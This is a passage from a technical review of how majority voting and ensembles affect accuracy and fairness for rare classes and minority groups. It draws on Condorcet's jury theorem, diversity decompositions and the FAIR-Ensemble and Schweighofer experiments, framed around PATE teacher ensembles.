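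The same two groups also fare differently under a majority vote. If three independent votes decide each case, a person whose chance per vote is p succeeds with probability 3p² − 2p³. That is about 84% for everyone in the first group. In the second group it is 100% for one half and 50% for the other, so the average stays at 75%. The majority vote therefore creates a gap of about 9 points between groups that have the same average success rate on a single vote.

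Dwork and Ilvento also identify safe cases. If each college treats all equally qualified applicants identically, combining two colleges in this way preserves parity between groups. When advertisers compete to show a person a single advert, Dwork and Ilvento recommend picking one advertiser at random and applying only its fair classifier, which preserves fairness but shows people fewer adverts overall. They conclude that testing components one by one cannot establish whether a system is fair, and that components which look unfair can form a fair system. An audit of PATE would therefore have to test the vote as well as the teachers.

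### Guarantees for votes

Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, explain why guarantees for a lottery do not carry over to a majority vote. A classic theorem limits the vote's error rate to twice its members' average error rate. This is only an upper limit, and controlling the gap between two groups also requires a lower one. If members are wrong 10% of the time in both groups, the theorem allows the vote's error rate to be anywhere from 0% to 20% in each, and so allows a gap of up to 20 points.

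They start instead from an exact relation. For any one group, let g be the members' average error rate, r their average error rate on the cases that the vote gets right, and w their average error rate on the cases that it gets wrong. The vote's error rate is then

v = (g − r) / (w − r)

Suppose g is 20% in both groups. If r is 5% and w is 80% in the first group, the vote is wrong 20% of the time, the same as g. If r is 15% and w is 65% in the second group, the vote is wrong 10% of the time. The members are equally accurate in both groups, but their mistakes are more scattered in the second, so the vote corrects more of them.

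Bastian and colleagues bound these quantities in each group to get an upper bound on the vote's fairness gap. It applies to two labels and two groups, and holds with high probability for new cases from the same population. Such bounds are weak for small groups. An older bound for lotteries, by Oneto and colleagues, adds a safety margin for each group. At 95% confidence, this margin is at least 53 percentage points for a group with 10 examples and about 9 for a group with 500. The newer bounds are tighter but also loosen as a group shrinks.

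*Improving Fairness with Ensemble Combination* (Bian, 2026) examines whether biases cancel in a weighted vote as errors do. Bian measures "discriminative risk", the share of people for whom a classifier's output changes when a tester alters only their protected attribute, such as sex. This doesn't measure gaps between groups, so a classifier that ignores sex has no discriminative risk even if it rejects most women because of their job histories.

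The proof uses the voting margin, which is the winner's share of the votes minus the runner-up's. Suppose 50 members vote 30 to 20, a margin of 20 points. Each member that switches sides reduces the lead by two votes, so the result can change only if at least five members, or 10%, switch. In general, the share that switches must be at least half the margin. If φ is the share of members whose output changes for a given person and γ is the margin, it follows that

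discriminative risk of the vote ≤ 2 × average of (φ / γ)

Since γ is never above 1, this limit is always at least twice the members' average risk. It therefore caps how much worse the vote can be, but cannot show that the vote is better. The vote can be worse. For example, if three classifiers each change their output for a different 10% of people, and every change overturns a two-to-one majority, the vote changes for 30%.

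Bian's second bound, which depends on how often two randomly drawn members both change their output for the same person, can show an improvement. Suppose 50 members each change their output for 4% of people, and the margin is at least 80 points in 99% of cases. The first bound limits the vote's risk to 11%. The second limits it to about 2.5% if the members change independently, but only to 26% if they all change for the same people. Variety among members therefore helps when margins are wide, but members that often disagree also tend to produce narrow margins. Bian concludes that the cancelling of biases is "not as obvious" as the cancelling of errors.

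These bounds allow more than two labels and do not assume that ensemble members are independent. They require a protected attribute that a tester can alter without changing anything else. An image of an 8 has no such attribute, so we cannot use the bounds to determine whether a vote will recognise a rare digit.

In *OxEnsemble*, Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025) prove a result closer to that question. They built ensembles for medical images and focused on recall (the true-positive rate), which here is the share of ill patients the classifier detects. Their theorem requires the ensemble to be "competent" in every group. This condition concerns the share of ensemble members that are wrong about each ill patient. For every number t from 0 up to one half, shares between t and one half must be more common than shares between one half and 1 − t. Roughly, correct majorities must outnumber wrong majorities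 of similar size.

Under this condition, the vote's recall in each group is at least as high as the members' average. If every member detects at least 70% of ill patients in every group, the vote does too. The gap in recall between groups may still grow, because one group can gain more than another, and the theorem only loosely limits that growth.

An owner can check the condition on data held back from training, but a small group may have few cases to spare. The smallest group in one of the datasets had only 60 positive examples. Rystrøm and colleagues therefore also proved that the condition holds if every member's recall exceeds 50% in every group and the members' errors are independent. Independent members with recall below 50% in a group fail the condition, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a group whose cases most members miss.

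## When does a vote correct errors on the minority, and when does it make them worse?

The theorem of Rystrøm and colleagues applies to independent members that each detect more than half of a group's cases. The same threshold appears in the study of juries, where the Marquis de Condorcet produced the first such result in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. Because of this threshold, the same vote can help a common class and harm a rare one.

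### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet considered a majority vote between two options, such as guilty and innocent. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability p of being right, and that the votes are independent, so one voter's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. With an odd number n of voters, the majority is right with probability

V(n, p) = Σ (n choose k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

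Each term is the probability of exactly k correct votes. For 11 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the terms are 22.1% for six correct votes, 23.6% for seven, 17.7% for eight, 8.9% for nine and 3.0% for ten or eleven together. They add up to about 75%, which is the probability that the majority is right. Adding voters brings this total closer to 100% if p is above one half and closer to 0% if p is below it. Voters who are right 40% of the time are wrong 60% of the time, so a majority of 11 is wrong in about 75% of cases.

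Now suppose that 11 teachers sort images into 3s and 8s. Each classifies 80% of the 3s correctly but only 40% of the 8s, because it was trained on few 8s. If Condorcet's assumptions hold within each class, the vote classifies 99% of the 3s correctly and 25% of the 8s. The accuracy gap grows from 40 points to 74, whereas picking one teacher at random would keep it at 40. With 101 equally accurate teachers, the gap would be 98 points. On a test set with ten 3s for every 8, overall accuracy would still rise from 76% for the average teacher to 92% for the vote of 11.

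Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the independence of voters is in fundamental tension with their competence. A similar tension applies to teachers, because training them on separate shards makes them more independent but less competent.

### More than two labels

In lecture notes on ensembles, Riddle (1999) states that voting increases the error rate if the members make uncorrelated errors more than half of the time. This is true for two labels but too pessimistic for ten, because in a plurality vote the correct label only needs more votes than any other single label.

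Suppose each teacher has a 40% chance of labelling a certain image of an 8 correctly. If the wrong votes are spread evenly over the nine other digits, each of those digits gets less than 7% of the votes on average, and 8 usually wins. But if half of all votes go to 3, and the other 10% are spread over the remaining eight digits, 3 usually wins. The table shows how often a vote of independent teachers is right, with ties broken at random.

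| Teachers | Two labels, 60% right | Two labels, 40% right | Ten labels, 40% right, errors scattered | Ten labels, 40% right, 50% vote for one wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 84% | 36% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | over 99.9% | 14% |

For a given image, let p be the probability that a teacher gives the correct label, and q the probability that it gives the most common wrong one. As the number of independent teachers grows, the vote becomes almost certain to be right if p is greater than q, and almost certain to be wrong if q is greater than p. With two labels, q equals 1 − p, so p must exceed one half, which is Condorcet's threshold. With ten labels, a p slightly above 10% can be enough if every wrong label is less likely than the correct one. Disagreement therefore removes confusion about a rare digit only if the teachers who are wrong also disagree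 with one another.

When the correct class has only a narrow lead, a vote needs many teachers to pick it reliably. If the right digit gets 40% of votes on average and one rival gets 35%, a vote among 101 teachers is correct only about 72% of the time. In PATE, adding teachers also leaves each one with less training data, which may lower its chance of being right before the extra votes can help.

Uniyal and colleagues' idea that combining decisions reduces confusion about the 8 would thus be correct if the teachers' errors on 8s were spread across many digits. They may not be, since a handwritten 8 with an open loop looks like a 3 to almost any reader. In their SVHN results, accuracy on the 8 was below 5%, as one would expect if most teachers mistook 8s for the same few digits. The student's training could also have caused the low accuracy, and we can't tell without the vote counts.

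The condition applies to each image separately, so the average accuracy on a class can be misleading. In the earlier example with two labels and 11 teachers, half of the 8s might be clear and half sloppy. If each teacher reads a clear 8 correctly 90% of the time and a sloppy one 30% of the time, its average is 60%, which is above the threshold. The vote gets nearly all the clear 8s right but only 8% of the sloppy ones, so its accuracy on the class is 54%, which is worse than a single teacher's. The vote can also do better than a single teacher when the average is below the threshold. If the two figures are 70% and 10%, the average teacher scores 40% and the vote 46%.

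For a very large ensemble, accuracy on a class is the share of its images for which p exceeds q. Voting helps the class if that share is larger than the teachers' average accuracy on that class, and harms it if smaller.

### Good and bad diversity

Most diversity measures do not account for which wrong answers are popular. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) examined ten such measures in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*. In their example, two of three classifiers are always right and the third is always wrong, so the majority is always right. Replacing one of the good classifiers with another that is always wrong makes the majority always wrong. One of the ten measures, based on how evenly the members split between right and wrong, gives both ensembles the highest possible score.

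Brown and Kuncheva (2010) solved this in *“Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles* by splitting disagreement into a helpful part and a harmful part. Their derivation assumes two labels and an odd number T of members. If c members label an image correctly, the average member error on that image is (T − c)/T.

If the vote is right, its error is 0. The dissenters are the T − c members who were wrong, and subtracting their share, (T − c)/T, from the average member error gives 0. If the vote is wrong, its error is 1. The dissenters are now the c members who were right, and adding their share, c/T, to the average member error gives 1. Averaging over all images produces the formula

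vote error = average member error − good diversity + bad diversity

Good diversity is the share of all votes, across all images, that dissent from a correct ensemble decision. Bad diversity is the share of all votes that dissent from an incorrect one.

If 7 of 11 teachers get an image right, the average member error is 4/11 and the four dissenters contribute 4/11 of good diversity, so the vote error is 4/11 − 4/11 = 0. If only 4 of 11 get an image right, the average member error is 7/11 and the four dissenters contribute 4/11 of bad diversity, so the vote error is 7/11 + 4/11 = 1. The teachers split seven to four on both images, but the vote corrects four mistakes on the first and discards four correct answers on the second.

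Whole classes can differ in the same way. Suppose every image is one of these two kinds, and the first kind makes up 90% of the images of a common digit but only 40% of the 8s.

| | Common digit | Digit 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average member error | 39.1% | 52.7% |
| Good diversity | 32.7% | 14.5% |
| Bad diversity | 3.6% | 21.8% |
| Vote error | 10.0% | 60.0% |

The teachers are about 14 points less accurate on 8s than on the common digit, but their vote is 50 points less accurate. An auditor who counted only dissenting votes would find 36% in both classes and see no sign of a problem.

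Stapenhurst and Brown give a formula in *Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Non-Stationary Learning* by which two changed answers are enough to reverse a seven-to-four vote. If two more teachers learned to recognise the second kind of 8, the vote would classify every 8 of that kind correctly.

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) note in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, citing work by Didaci and colleagues, that the decomposition also extends to more than two labels. In the earlier vote of 20 for the correct 8, 17 for 3 and 13 for 5, good diversity is 60%. It could not be that high with two labels, because the dissenters would always be a minority. If three votes moved from 8 to 3, the 3 would win, and the 17 remaining votes for 8 would count as bad diversity. The votes for 5 would count as neither good nor bad diversity, because they would also be wrong.

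### The best and worst a vote can do

Brown and Kuncheva describe bad diversity as wasted votes, because a correct vote on the losing side has no effect. Correct votes beyond a bare majority are also wasted, since the ensemble would have been right without them. Brown and Kuncheva use this idea to explain how much an ensemble's accuracy can differ from its members' accuracy. If three classifiers are each right on 60% of the images, their majority vote can have an error rate anywhere from 10% to 60%. The error is lowest when exactly two members are right on 90% of the images and none on the rest. It is highest when all three are right on 40% of the images and exactly one is right on the other 60%.

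The same reasoning bounds the accuracy of a majority vote among 11 teachers on a rare class in a two-label task. At 40% accuracy, the teachers cast an average of 4.4 correct votes per image, and a majority requires six. The vote could be correct on 4.4/6, or about 73%, of the images if no correct votes were wasted, but on none if as many as possible were wasted. At 60% accuracy, the range is 27% to 100%. Diversity could therefore correct errors on a class that most teachers misclassify, but only if their correct votes fell on the same images in groups of exactly six, which nothing in ordinary training encourages.

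Spreading the correct answers evenly across images, which looks like ideal diversity, makes the vote more accurate above the threshold and less accurate below it. Kuncheva and Whitaker discuss seven classifiers that are each right on 60 of 100 images, which makes 420 correct votes in all. If all seven are right on the same 60 images, the vote is 60% accurate. If the correct votes are spread as evenly as possible, every image gets four or five and the vote is always right. If each classifier is right on only 40 images, there are 280 correct votes. An even spread then gives every image two or three, and the vote is always wrong.

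In a simulation, Brown and Kuncheva scattered points over a tilted chessboard pattern and built thousands of classifiers, each of which divided the board with one random straight line. They combined these into ensembles of up to 1,001 members. Ensembles drawn from all the lines, most of them barely better than guessing, gained more from voting than ensembles drawn from the most accurate quarter of a larger pool, but the selected lines still produced the more accurate vote. The balance of good and bad diversity varied widely between ensembles of three members and varied little between large ones. The simulation had no rare class, and every line was right on more than half of the board, so the simulation did not include members below the 50% threshold.

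### Correlated errors

Real classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same inputs, as may happen among language models trained on much the same text. A simple model shows the effect on a vote. Suppose that on a fraction r of the images all teachers give the same answer, which is right with probability p, and on the other images each teacher is right independently with probability p. The correlation between any two teachers' errors is then exactly r, and the vote's accuracy is

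r · p + (1 − r) · V(n, p)

where V(n, p) is Condorcet's formula. For 11 teachers and r = 0.5, the vote is right about 68% of the time if p is 60%, compared with 75% for independent teachers. If p is 40%, it is right 32% of the time, compared with 25%. Correlation thus weakens the vote in both directions. It takes away some of the benefit to a common class, and it protects a rare class from some of the harm. When r reaches 1, the teachers act as one, and the vote neither helps nor harms anyone.

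Separate shards do not prevent such correlation. If the owner deals out the records at random, one teacher's training reveals almost nothing about another's, so their answers to any given image are close to independent. But some images are harder than others for every teacher. Where the probability p of a correct answer varies from image to image, the correlation between two teachers' errors across the class is

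(variance of p) / (m · (1 − m))

where m is the average of p. For the 8s in the earlier example, half of them clear and half sloppy, p is 0.9 or 0.3. The variance is 0.09 and m is 0.6, so the correlation is 0.09/0.24 = 0.375.

The correlation between errors does not determine the outcome of the vote on its own. In the first model, 11 teachers with an accuracy of 60% and a correlation of 0.375 reach 70% when they vote. In the example with clear and sloppy 8s, teachers with the same accuracy and correlation fall to 54%. The two cases differ in the number of images on which the typical teacher is wrong. Measuring how strongly errors correlate therefore cannot replace checking which images the majority gets wrong.

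For ensembles that average probabilities, Kuncheva and Whitaker cite a formula by Tumer and Ghosh. It concerns added error, which is the error beyond what even a perfect classifier would make on ambiguous inputs. With L equally good members whose errors have a correlation of δ,

added error of the ensemble = added error of one member × (1 + δ(L − 1)) / L

Eleven uncorrelated members reduce the added error to 1/11, or 9%, of a single member's. With a correlation of 0.5 the figure is 55%, and adding members cannot bring it below 50%. A negative correlation would be better than none, but 11 classifiers cannot all have a correlation below −0.1 with one another. Kuncheva and Whitaker point out that the formula's assumptions do not strictly hold. The formula treats a classifier's estimates for different labels as independent, for example, although they must add up to one.

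### What averaging leaves behind

Wood and colleagues prove a more general result, which separates random error from shared error. For several common ways of scoring probabilities and numerical predictions,

expected error of the ensemble = average bias + average variance − diversity

The formula also includes a term for noise in the labels, which is zero when the right answer is certain. Bias and variance are used in their statistical sense, over repeated training runs, and diversity is how far the members' outputs are from the ensemble's. For squared error, the formula applies to an ensemble that takes the ordinary average of its members' outputs.

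Suppose teachers give a certain image of an 8 an average probability of 0.4 of being an 8, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between teachers. The ideal output is 1. The squared bias is 0.6² = 0.36 and the variance is 0.2² = 0.04, so a single teacher has an expected squared error of 0.40. If 11 independent teachers average their probabilities, diversity is 0.036 and the expected error falls to 0.364. With 250 equally good teachers, it would be 0.3602. Adding more teachers cannot bring the error below 0.36, because they all tend to give this 8 too low a probability.

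Wood and colleagues show that an ensemble's bias equals the average bias of its members whenever they belong to the same family, such as networks with one architecture that differ only in their data and random starting points. Diversity in such an ensemble can never exceed the members' average variance, so it can cancel random error but not the error they share. If members come from different families, their typical outputs can differ, and the ensemble's bias can be lower than their average bias. Mixing architectures may therefore reduce shared error on a rare class, which adding more shards cannot do.

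For a majority vote, Wood and colleagues prove that the effect of diversity on the error rate always depends on the correct label, so they measure the effects of bias, variance and diversity on the error rate directly. If each of 11 teachers has a 40% chance of labelling an image correctly in a two-label task, the typical answer is wrong, so the effect of bias is an error rate of 100%. Random variation makes some teachers right by luck, which lowers the average teacher's error rate by 40 points, to 60%. Voting averages out part of this variation and raises the error rate by 15 points, to 75%. For a class below the threshold, random variation is the only source of correct answers, so an ensemble that averages it away increases the error rate.

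Experiments by Wood and colleagues also give a reason not to judge an ensemble by its diversity. They trained small networks, with 20 units in the hidden layer, and large ones, with 100, on random samples of MNIST. The ensemble of small networks was more diverse, but the ensemble of large networks was more accurate because each network had less bias and variance. When they varied only the number of decision trees in an ensemble, diversity accounted for over 99% of the differences in how much voting reduced error. When they fixed the number at ten and varied the depth of the trees, it accounted for only 59%, because depth also changes the quality of each tree. Dividing a dataset into more shards likewise changes both the number of teachers and their quality. The experiments measured error over all classes together, so they do not show what happened to any one digit.

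### Diversity and the recognition of rare classes

Shuo Wang and Xin Yao took up the question of single classes in *Theoretical study of the relationship between diversity and single-class measures* (2009) and, at greater length, in *Relationships between diversity of classification ensembles and single-class performance measures* (2013). They measured diversity with the Q statistic, which compares two classifiers at a time:

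Q = (ab − cd) / (ab + cd)

Here a is the number of images both teachers get right, b the number both get wrong, and c and d the numbers that only the first or only the second gets right. Suppose two teachers see 100 images of the digit 8 and each recognises 40. If both recognise the same 30, then a = 30, b = 50 and c = d = 10, so Q = (1,500 − 100)/(1,500 + 100) = 0.875. If they have only 16 in common, then a = 16, b = 36 and c = d = 24, so Q = 0, which is the average value for independent classifiers. For an ensemble, Q is the average over all pairs, and a lower Q means more diversity.

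Wang and Yao related Q to recall on the rare class, to precision (here the share of images labelled as 8s that are 8s) and to the F-measure. The F-measure is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. Kuncheva and colleagues had described the best and worst patterns of votes, and Wang and Yao built on these to work out which patterns are good or bad when one class is rare. They found six situations that differ in how these measures respond to diversity.

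A calculation with Condorcet's formula shows why there is no single answer. Suppose 11 classifiers look for 8s in a set of 1,000 digits, 100 of which are 8s, and each classifier mistakes 5% of the other digits for 8s. The classifiers are either identical or make independent errors within each class.

| Members' recall | Members | Recall of the vote | Precision of the vote | F-measure of the vote |
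|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Identical | 60% | 57% | 0.59 |
| 60% | Independent | 75% | almost 100% | 0.86 |
| 40% | Identical | 40% | 47% | 0.43 |
| 40% | Independent | 25% | almost 100% | 0.40 |

Diversity improves precision in both cases because false alarms rarely coincide. It improves recall only if the members recognise more than half of the 8s. When each member has a recall of 40%, the diverse ensemble is almost never wrong when it outputs 8, but it misses three quarters of the 8s. Measuring only precision would hide these misses, which matter when the minority class is a rare illness.

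Wang and Yao then tested the relationship on artificial data and on real benchmark datasets with very uneven classes. They found that diversity correlated strongly with the performance measures and generally had a positive effect on the minority class. It also improved two measures of overall performance, the AUC (the probability that a classifier ranks a random minority case above a random majority case) and the G-mean (the geometric mean of the recall on each class).

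This is the most direct evidence that diversity can help a rare class, and it suggests that harmful patterns were not the rule in the ensembles they tested, though they may be common elsewhere. A correlation across ensembles also cannot show that disagreement caused the improvement, since a change in training that makes members disagree more may also make them recognise more of the rare class. The tree-depth experiment of Wood and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate these two effects. Resampling is one change that can have both. *CLIMB* (2025), a benchmark of methods for learning from tables with uneven classes, reports that discarding most of the common examples before training improves recall on the rare class but lowers precision. That could lift members over the 50% threshold, and a vote would then remove many of the false alarms.

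In the doctoral thesis *Ensemble diversity for class imbalance learning*, Wang (2011) went on to build diversity into training. The method, AdaBoost.NC, trains members one after another and rewards them for differing from the rest. Combined with oversampling, which repeats examples of the rare class, it recognised that class well without losing overall performance. Oversampling also gave the rare class more weight in each member's training, so the success is not due to disagreement alone.

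Wang also examined tasks with more than two classes, where there may be several rare classes or several common ones. Both arrangements reduced performance significantly, and having several common classes appeared to do more harm. The PATE experiment has this second arrangement, with one rare digit and nine common ones.

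## Do ensembles help minorities when every member sees all the data?

The correlations Wang and Yao found don't show whether disagreement itself helps a rare class. Deep ensembles are a cleaner test because every network learns from the full dataset and nobody adds noise to the result. These ensembles usually raise accuracy for every group, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy doesn't reliably gain the most.

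### Gains on the hardest classes

Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023), in *FAIR-Ensemble*, trained up to 50 networks with the same design, settings and data. The networks differed only in their random starting values, the order of the training images, and random alterations to those images, such as flips and crops. The researchers averaged the networks' predictions, usually across 20 networks. Two of their datasets, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, contain small photographs in 100 and 200 classes, respectively. On each, they tracked the ten classes with the highest accuracy and the ten with the lowest. The table gives results for four of their twelve combinations of dataset and network design.

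| Dataset and design | Best ten, one network | Best ten, 20 networks | Worst ten, one network | Worst ten, 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 92.0% | 94.2% | 49.7% | 59.1% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 91.5% | 92.9% | 44.4% | 57.3% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet9 | 82.8% | 86.7% | 15.2% | 23.6% |
| TinyImageNet, VGG16 | 89.2% | 90.3% | 26.2% | 38.7% |

Across all twelve, the worst classes gained 5 to 13 percentage points and the best gained 1 to 4, so the accuracy gap narrowed. Average accuracy levelled off after four or five networks, but accuracy on the worst classes was still rising at 20 and flattened slowly towards 50. The worst classes also gained more when the test images were damaged, for example by artificial snow. Their largest relative gain was 20% at the mildest level of damage and 40% at the most severe.

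Relative gains look larger for classes that start with low accuracy. The rise from 15.2% to 23.6% is a relative gain of 55%, but only 8.4 points. In that example, the ensemble removed 10% of the errors on the worst classes and 22% of those on the best. The best classes lost the larger share of their errors in nine of the twelve combinations. The gap between the best and worst classes narrowed partly because a class at 92% accuracy cannot gain more than 8 points.

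These worst classes are also hard to recognise rather than rare, since both datasets have 500 training images of every class. On CIFAR-100, boys, girls, seals, otters and lizards were among the ten worst classes for all six designs. Their accuracy is probably low because they resemble other classes, so the result is weak evidence about a class that is easy to recognise but has few examples.

### Did the choice of classes inflate the gain?

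Ko and colleagues write that they chose the best and worst classes by the accuracy of one network, and report accuracy on the test images. They mention no separate images for choosing the classes. If they used the test images for both, the comparison exaggerates the gain on the worst classes. A class can be among the ten worst because it is hard or because that network happened to do badly on it. Another network would do better on the classes where the first happened to do badly, and so would an ensemble, even if combining networks had no effect. The same selection makes the gain on the best classes look too small.

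Suppose that a class's accuracy on CIFAR-100 varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that the 100 classes' average accuracies have a standard deviation of 13 points, which roughly fits the reported figures. A second network would then score about 2 points higher than the first on the first network's ten worst classes. By this rough estimate, selection could explain only about 2 of the 7 to 13 points that ensembles gained on those classes. Selection may matter more on TinyImageNet, which has only 50 test images per class instead of 100.

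The appendix instead lists the best and worst classes by the average test accuracy of the 20-network ensembles. If the main comparison used those lists, the exaggeration would largely disappear, because the choice would no longer favour classes on which the single network scored low by chance. Choosing the classes with one network and measuring the gain against another would have avoided the problem.

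### Blond men and high earners

A test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, avoids this problem because Ko and colleagues chose the group in advance. The networks had to tell blond hair from dark hair. About 15% of the people were blond, and 6% of those were men, so blond men made up about 0.9% of the dataset. Accuracy on blond men rose from 9.44% with one network to 21.80% with an ensemble of 20, while accuracy on the whole task rose from 92.02% to 94.04%.

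The ensemble more than doubled accuracy on this small group, but it still misclassified 78% of the blond men. The gain is also larger than a majority vote could produce if the 20 networks averaged the single network's 9.44% accuracy. They would then give about 1.9 correct answers per blond man. Even if the correct answers fell on the same images in groups of ten, and every ten-to-ten tie counted as correct, the vote could be right about at most 19% of the men, compared with the 22% observed. Averaging may have let a few confident networks outweigh many less confident ones. The single network may also have been worse than a typical one, in which case part of the gain comes from an unlucky baseline.

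Gains were much smaller on census records, where the task was to predict who earned over $50,000. With ten decision trees, accuracy on high earners rose from 55.6% to 56.0% for women, from 60.3% to 60.4% for men, and from 48.0% to 51.8% for people categorized as "other races". Ko and colleagues also describe an improvement for Black and American Indian people, but the figures they report for these two groups did not change.

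### Churn

To explain why some classes gained more, Ko and colleagues measured churn, the share of test images that two networks label differently, averaged over 100 random pairs of networks. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, churn was 8% on the best classes and 40% on the worst. On TinyImageNet, it was 9% and 33%. Designs with more churn gained more accuracy from ensembling, with correlations of 0.975 and 0.93 on the two datasets. Ko and colleagues conclude that the networks' failures on the worst classes are not systematic, so an ensemble can overcome them.

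Their figures support this only in part. On the worst TinyImageNet classes, a typical pair of networks gave the same label to 67% of the images. They can have agreed on the correct label for at most about 17%, which is the accuracy of one network, so they made the same mistake on about half of the images. The ensemble of 20 still misclassified 75% of the images in these classes. The same calculation for CIFAR-100 gives shared mistakes on at least 10% of the images, so more of the failures there could be random.

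Churn also counts every difference alike, including two different wrong answers, so it cannot separate good diversity from bad.

Most of the variation in training came from the order of the training images. With the order fixed, new starting values or new random alterations of the images made little difference to the course of training. In most combinations of network and dataset, varying only the order narrowed the gap between the best and worst classes more than varying all three, but for ResNet18 on TinyImageNet, varying the random alterations narrowed it most. Training each network on a subset of the data was the only variation that lowered accuracy on both the best and the worst classes.

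### Wider gaps between groups of people

Schweighofer and colleagues examined groups of people instead of classes. They trained 1,000 networks, ten for each combination of five designs, four prediction tasks and five repetitions. Three tasks were to predict age, gender or race from photographs in the FairFace collection, and the fourth was to recognise which chest X-rays in the CheXpert dataset had no abnormal finding. They also tested the face networks on UTKFace, a collection of photographs from other sources. They made 15 comparisons, six on each face collection and three on the X-rays, each between two groups such as men and women, people under and over 40, or white and non-white people.

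An ensemble of ten networks performed better than the average single network in all 15 comparisons. The table shows four of them. A positive change in either fairness measure means a wider gap.

| Test data | Prediction, and groups compared | Performance | Statistical parity difference | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Age, by gender | +2.2 points | +0.022 | +0.017 |
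| FairFace | Gender, by age | +1.4 points | −0.001 | −0.007 |
| UTKFace | Race, by age | +2.1 points | +0.013 | +0.007 |
| CheXpert | No finding, by age | +0.005 (AUC) | +0.001 | +0.008 |

On FairFace, ensembling significantly changed the fairness measures in four of the six comparisons, mainly where single networks already treated the groups unequally. The largest changes widened the gap between groups. Adding the second network widened it most, and the effect was stronger with larger networks. An ensemble that mixed three sizes of network had an effect of similar size.

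Both groups became significantly more accurate in every comparison, even when the fairness gap widened, so worst-group accuracy always rose. The age task, where one of the two labels counts as the favourable outcome, shows how this is possible. The ensemble wrongly gave that label less often to both men and women. It correctly gave the label more often to men, while the rate for women did not change. Statistical parity therefore worsened because the ensemble made fewer mistakes in women's favour, which is hard to call an injustice. The wider equal opportunity gap is a better reason for concern, because among people who should have received the favourable label, only men gained.

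### Which group disagrees more?

Schweighofer and colleagues traced the uneven gains to a measure of diversity that they calculated separately for each group:

diversity = average over the group's images of [log(average probability of the correct label) − average of log(probability of the correct label)]

Suppose two networks give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. The average is 0.65, and its logarithm is −0.431. The logarithms of 0.9 and 0.4 average −0.511, so the diversity, which is the difference between these two figures, is 0.08. If both networks gave 0.65, the diversity would be zero. Unlike churn, this measure reflects differences in confidence. In a two-label task, networks that give the correct label 0.9 and 0.6 choose the same label, but their diversity is 0.02.

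Ensembling changed the fairness gaps when the models' diversity differed substantially between the two groups, but not when it differed little. Some connection is guaranteed, because the diversity for a group is exactly the amount by which averaging reduces that group's log loss, a standard penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. In the experiments, the improved probabilities also led to better decisions, which the formula does not guarantee.

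Two further experiments varied the diversity deliberately. In one, Schweighofer and colleagues trained networks to distinguish T-shirts from shirts in FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Each input joined two pictures. In the first group, both were the same picture, and in the second, they were different pictures of the same kind of garment. The networks could rely on either picture or both, so they disagreed more about the second group. Combining the networks raised accuracy from 89.4% to 92.4%, but only the second group benefited noticeably, and the equal opportunity difference grew from 0.080 to 0.133.

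In the second experiment, one half of every input was a clear picture. The other half was pure noise for one group and a blend of noise and a second picture of the same kind of garment for the other. The researchers varied how much of the second picture showed through.

| Share of second picture in the blend | Accuracy gained by the ensemble | Equal opportunity difference, one network | Equal opportunity difference, ensemble |
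|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 points | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 20% | 1.7 points | 0.033 | 0.047 |
| 40% | 2.5 points | 0.069 | 0.105 |
| 100% | 3.0 points | 0.079 | 0.133 |

As the second picture became clearer, the difference in the networks' diversity between the two groups grew, and the ensemble widened the gap more. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of disagreement, because a clearer picture also gives the networks more information. It shows that networks can disagree more on a group with richer data, and that this group can gain more from an ensemble as a result.

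The benefit of an ensemble tends to be larger where its members disagree more, provided that the correct answer has enough support to win. This helps to reconcile the two studies. Ko and colleagues selected classes with low accuracy, and networks disagree a lot about images that they often get wrong. Schweighofer and colleagues grouped people by age, gender or race, and networks do not necessarily disagree most about the disadvantaged group. The studies also used different measures. Both found that ensembles raise accuracy for the worse-off group, and they conflict only on whether the gap shrinks. Ko and colleagues measured that gap in accuracy alone, which does not distinguish false positives from missed positives.

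### Separate thresholds for each group

Schweighofer and colleagues repaired many of the gaps with a method that Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016. With two labels, a classifier normally gives the positive label when its predicted probability exceeds 0.5. Hardt's method uses data held back from training to set a separate threshold for each group, maximizing accuracy while keeping a chosen fairness measure within a limit. Suppose a program detects 80% of ill men but only 70% of ill women at a threshold of 0.5. If another 10% of ill women have probabilities between 0.4 and 0.5, lowering the women's threshold to 0.4 closes the gap but causes more false alarms among healthy women.

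The method suits ensembles because their probabilities are better calibrated, meaning closer to actual frequencies. If a calibrated model gives 100 people a probability of 0.7, about 70 of them have the positive label. A single network may be almost certain about borderline faces yet wrong on half of them. If ten such networks split seven to three, their average is near 0.7, so their disagreement helps identify borderline cases. On FairFace, any threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 gave a single network similar accuracy, and the best value varied widely between training runs. The ensemble had a clear best threshold for each group that was consistent across runs.

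When the ensemble predicted gender, setting thresholds to target a statistical parity difference of 0.05 between age groups reduced the difference from 0.142 to 0.055. Accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 91.1%. Single networks reached a similar difference of 0.048, but with 89.4% accuracy. Thresholds can therefore reduce the gap between groups while preserving most of an ensemble's gain. Schweighofer and colleagues also tried giving the fairer networks more weight, but this did not significantly improve on equal weights.

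Thresholds chosen on one population can fail on another. When the researchers chose them on FairFace and applied them to UTKFace, the statistical parity difference between age groups in the race task rose from 0.132 to 0.149, although the target was 0.05. Where the gap was already below the target, the adjustment sometimes widened it, because the method allowed any gap up to the target.

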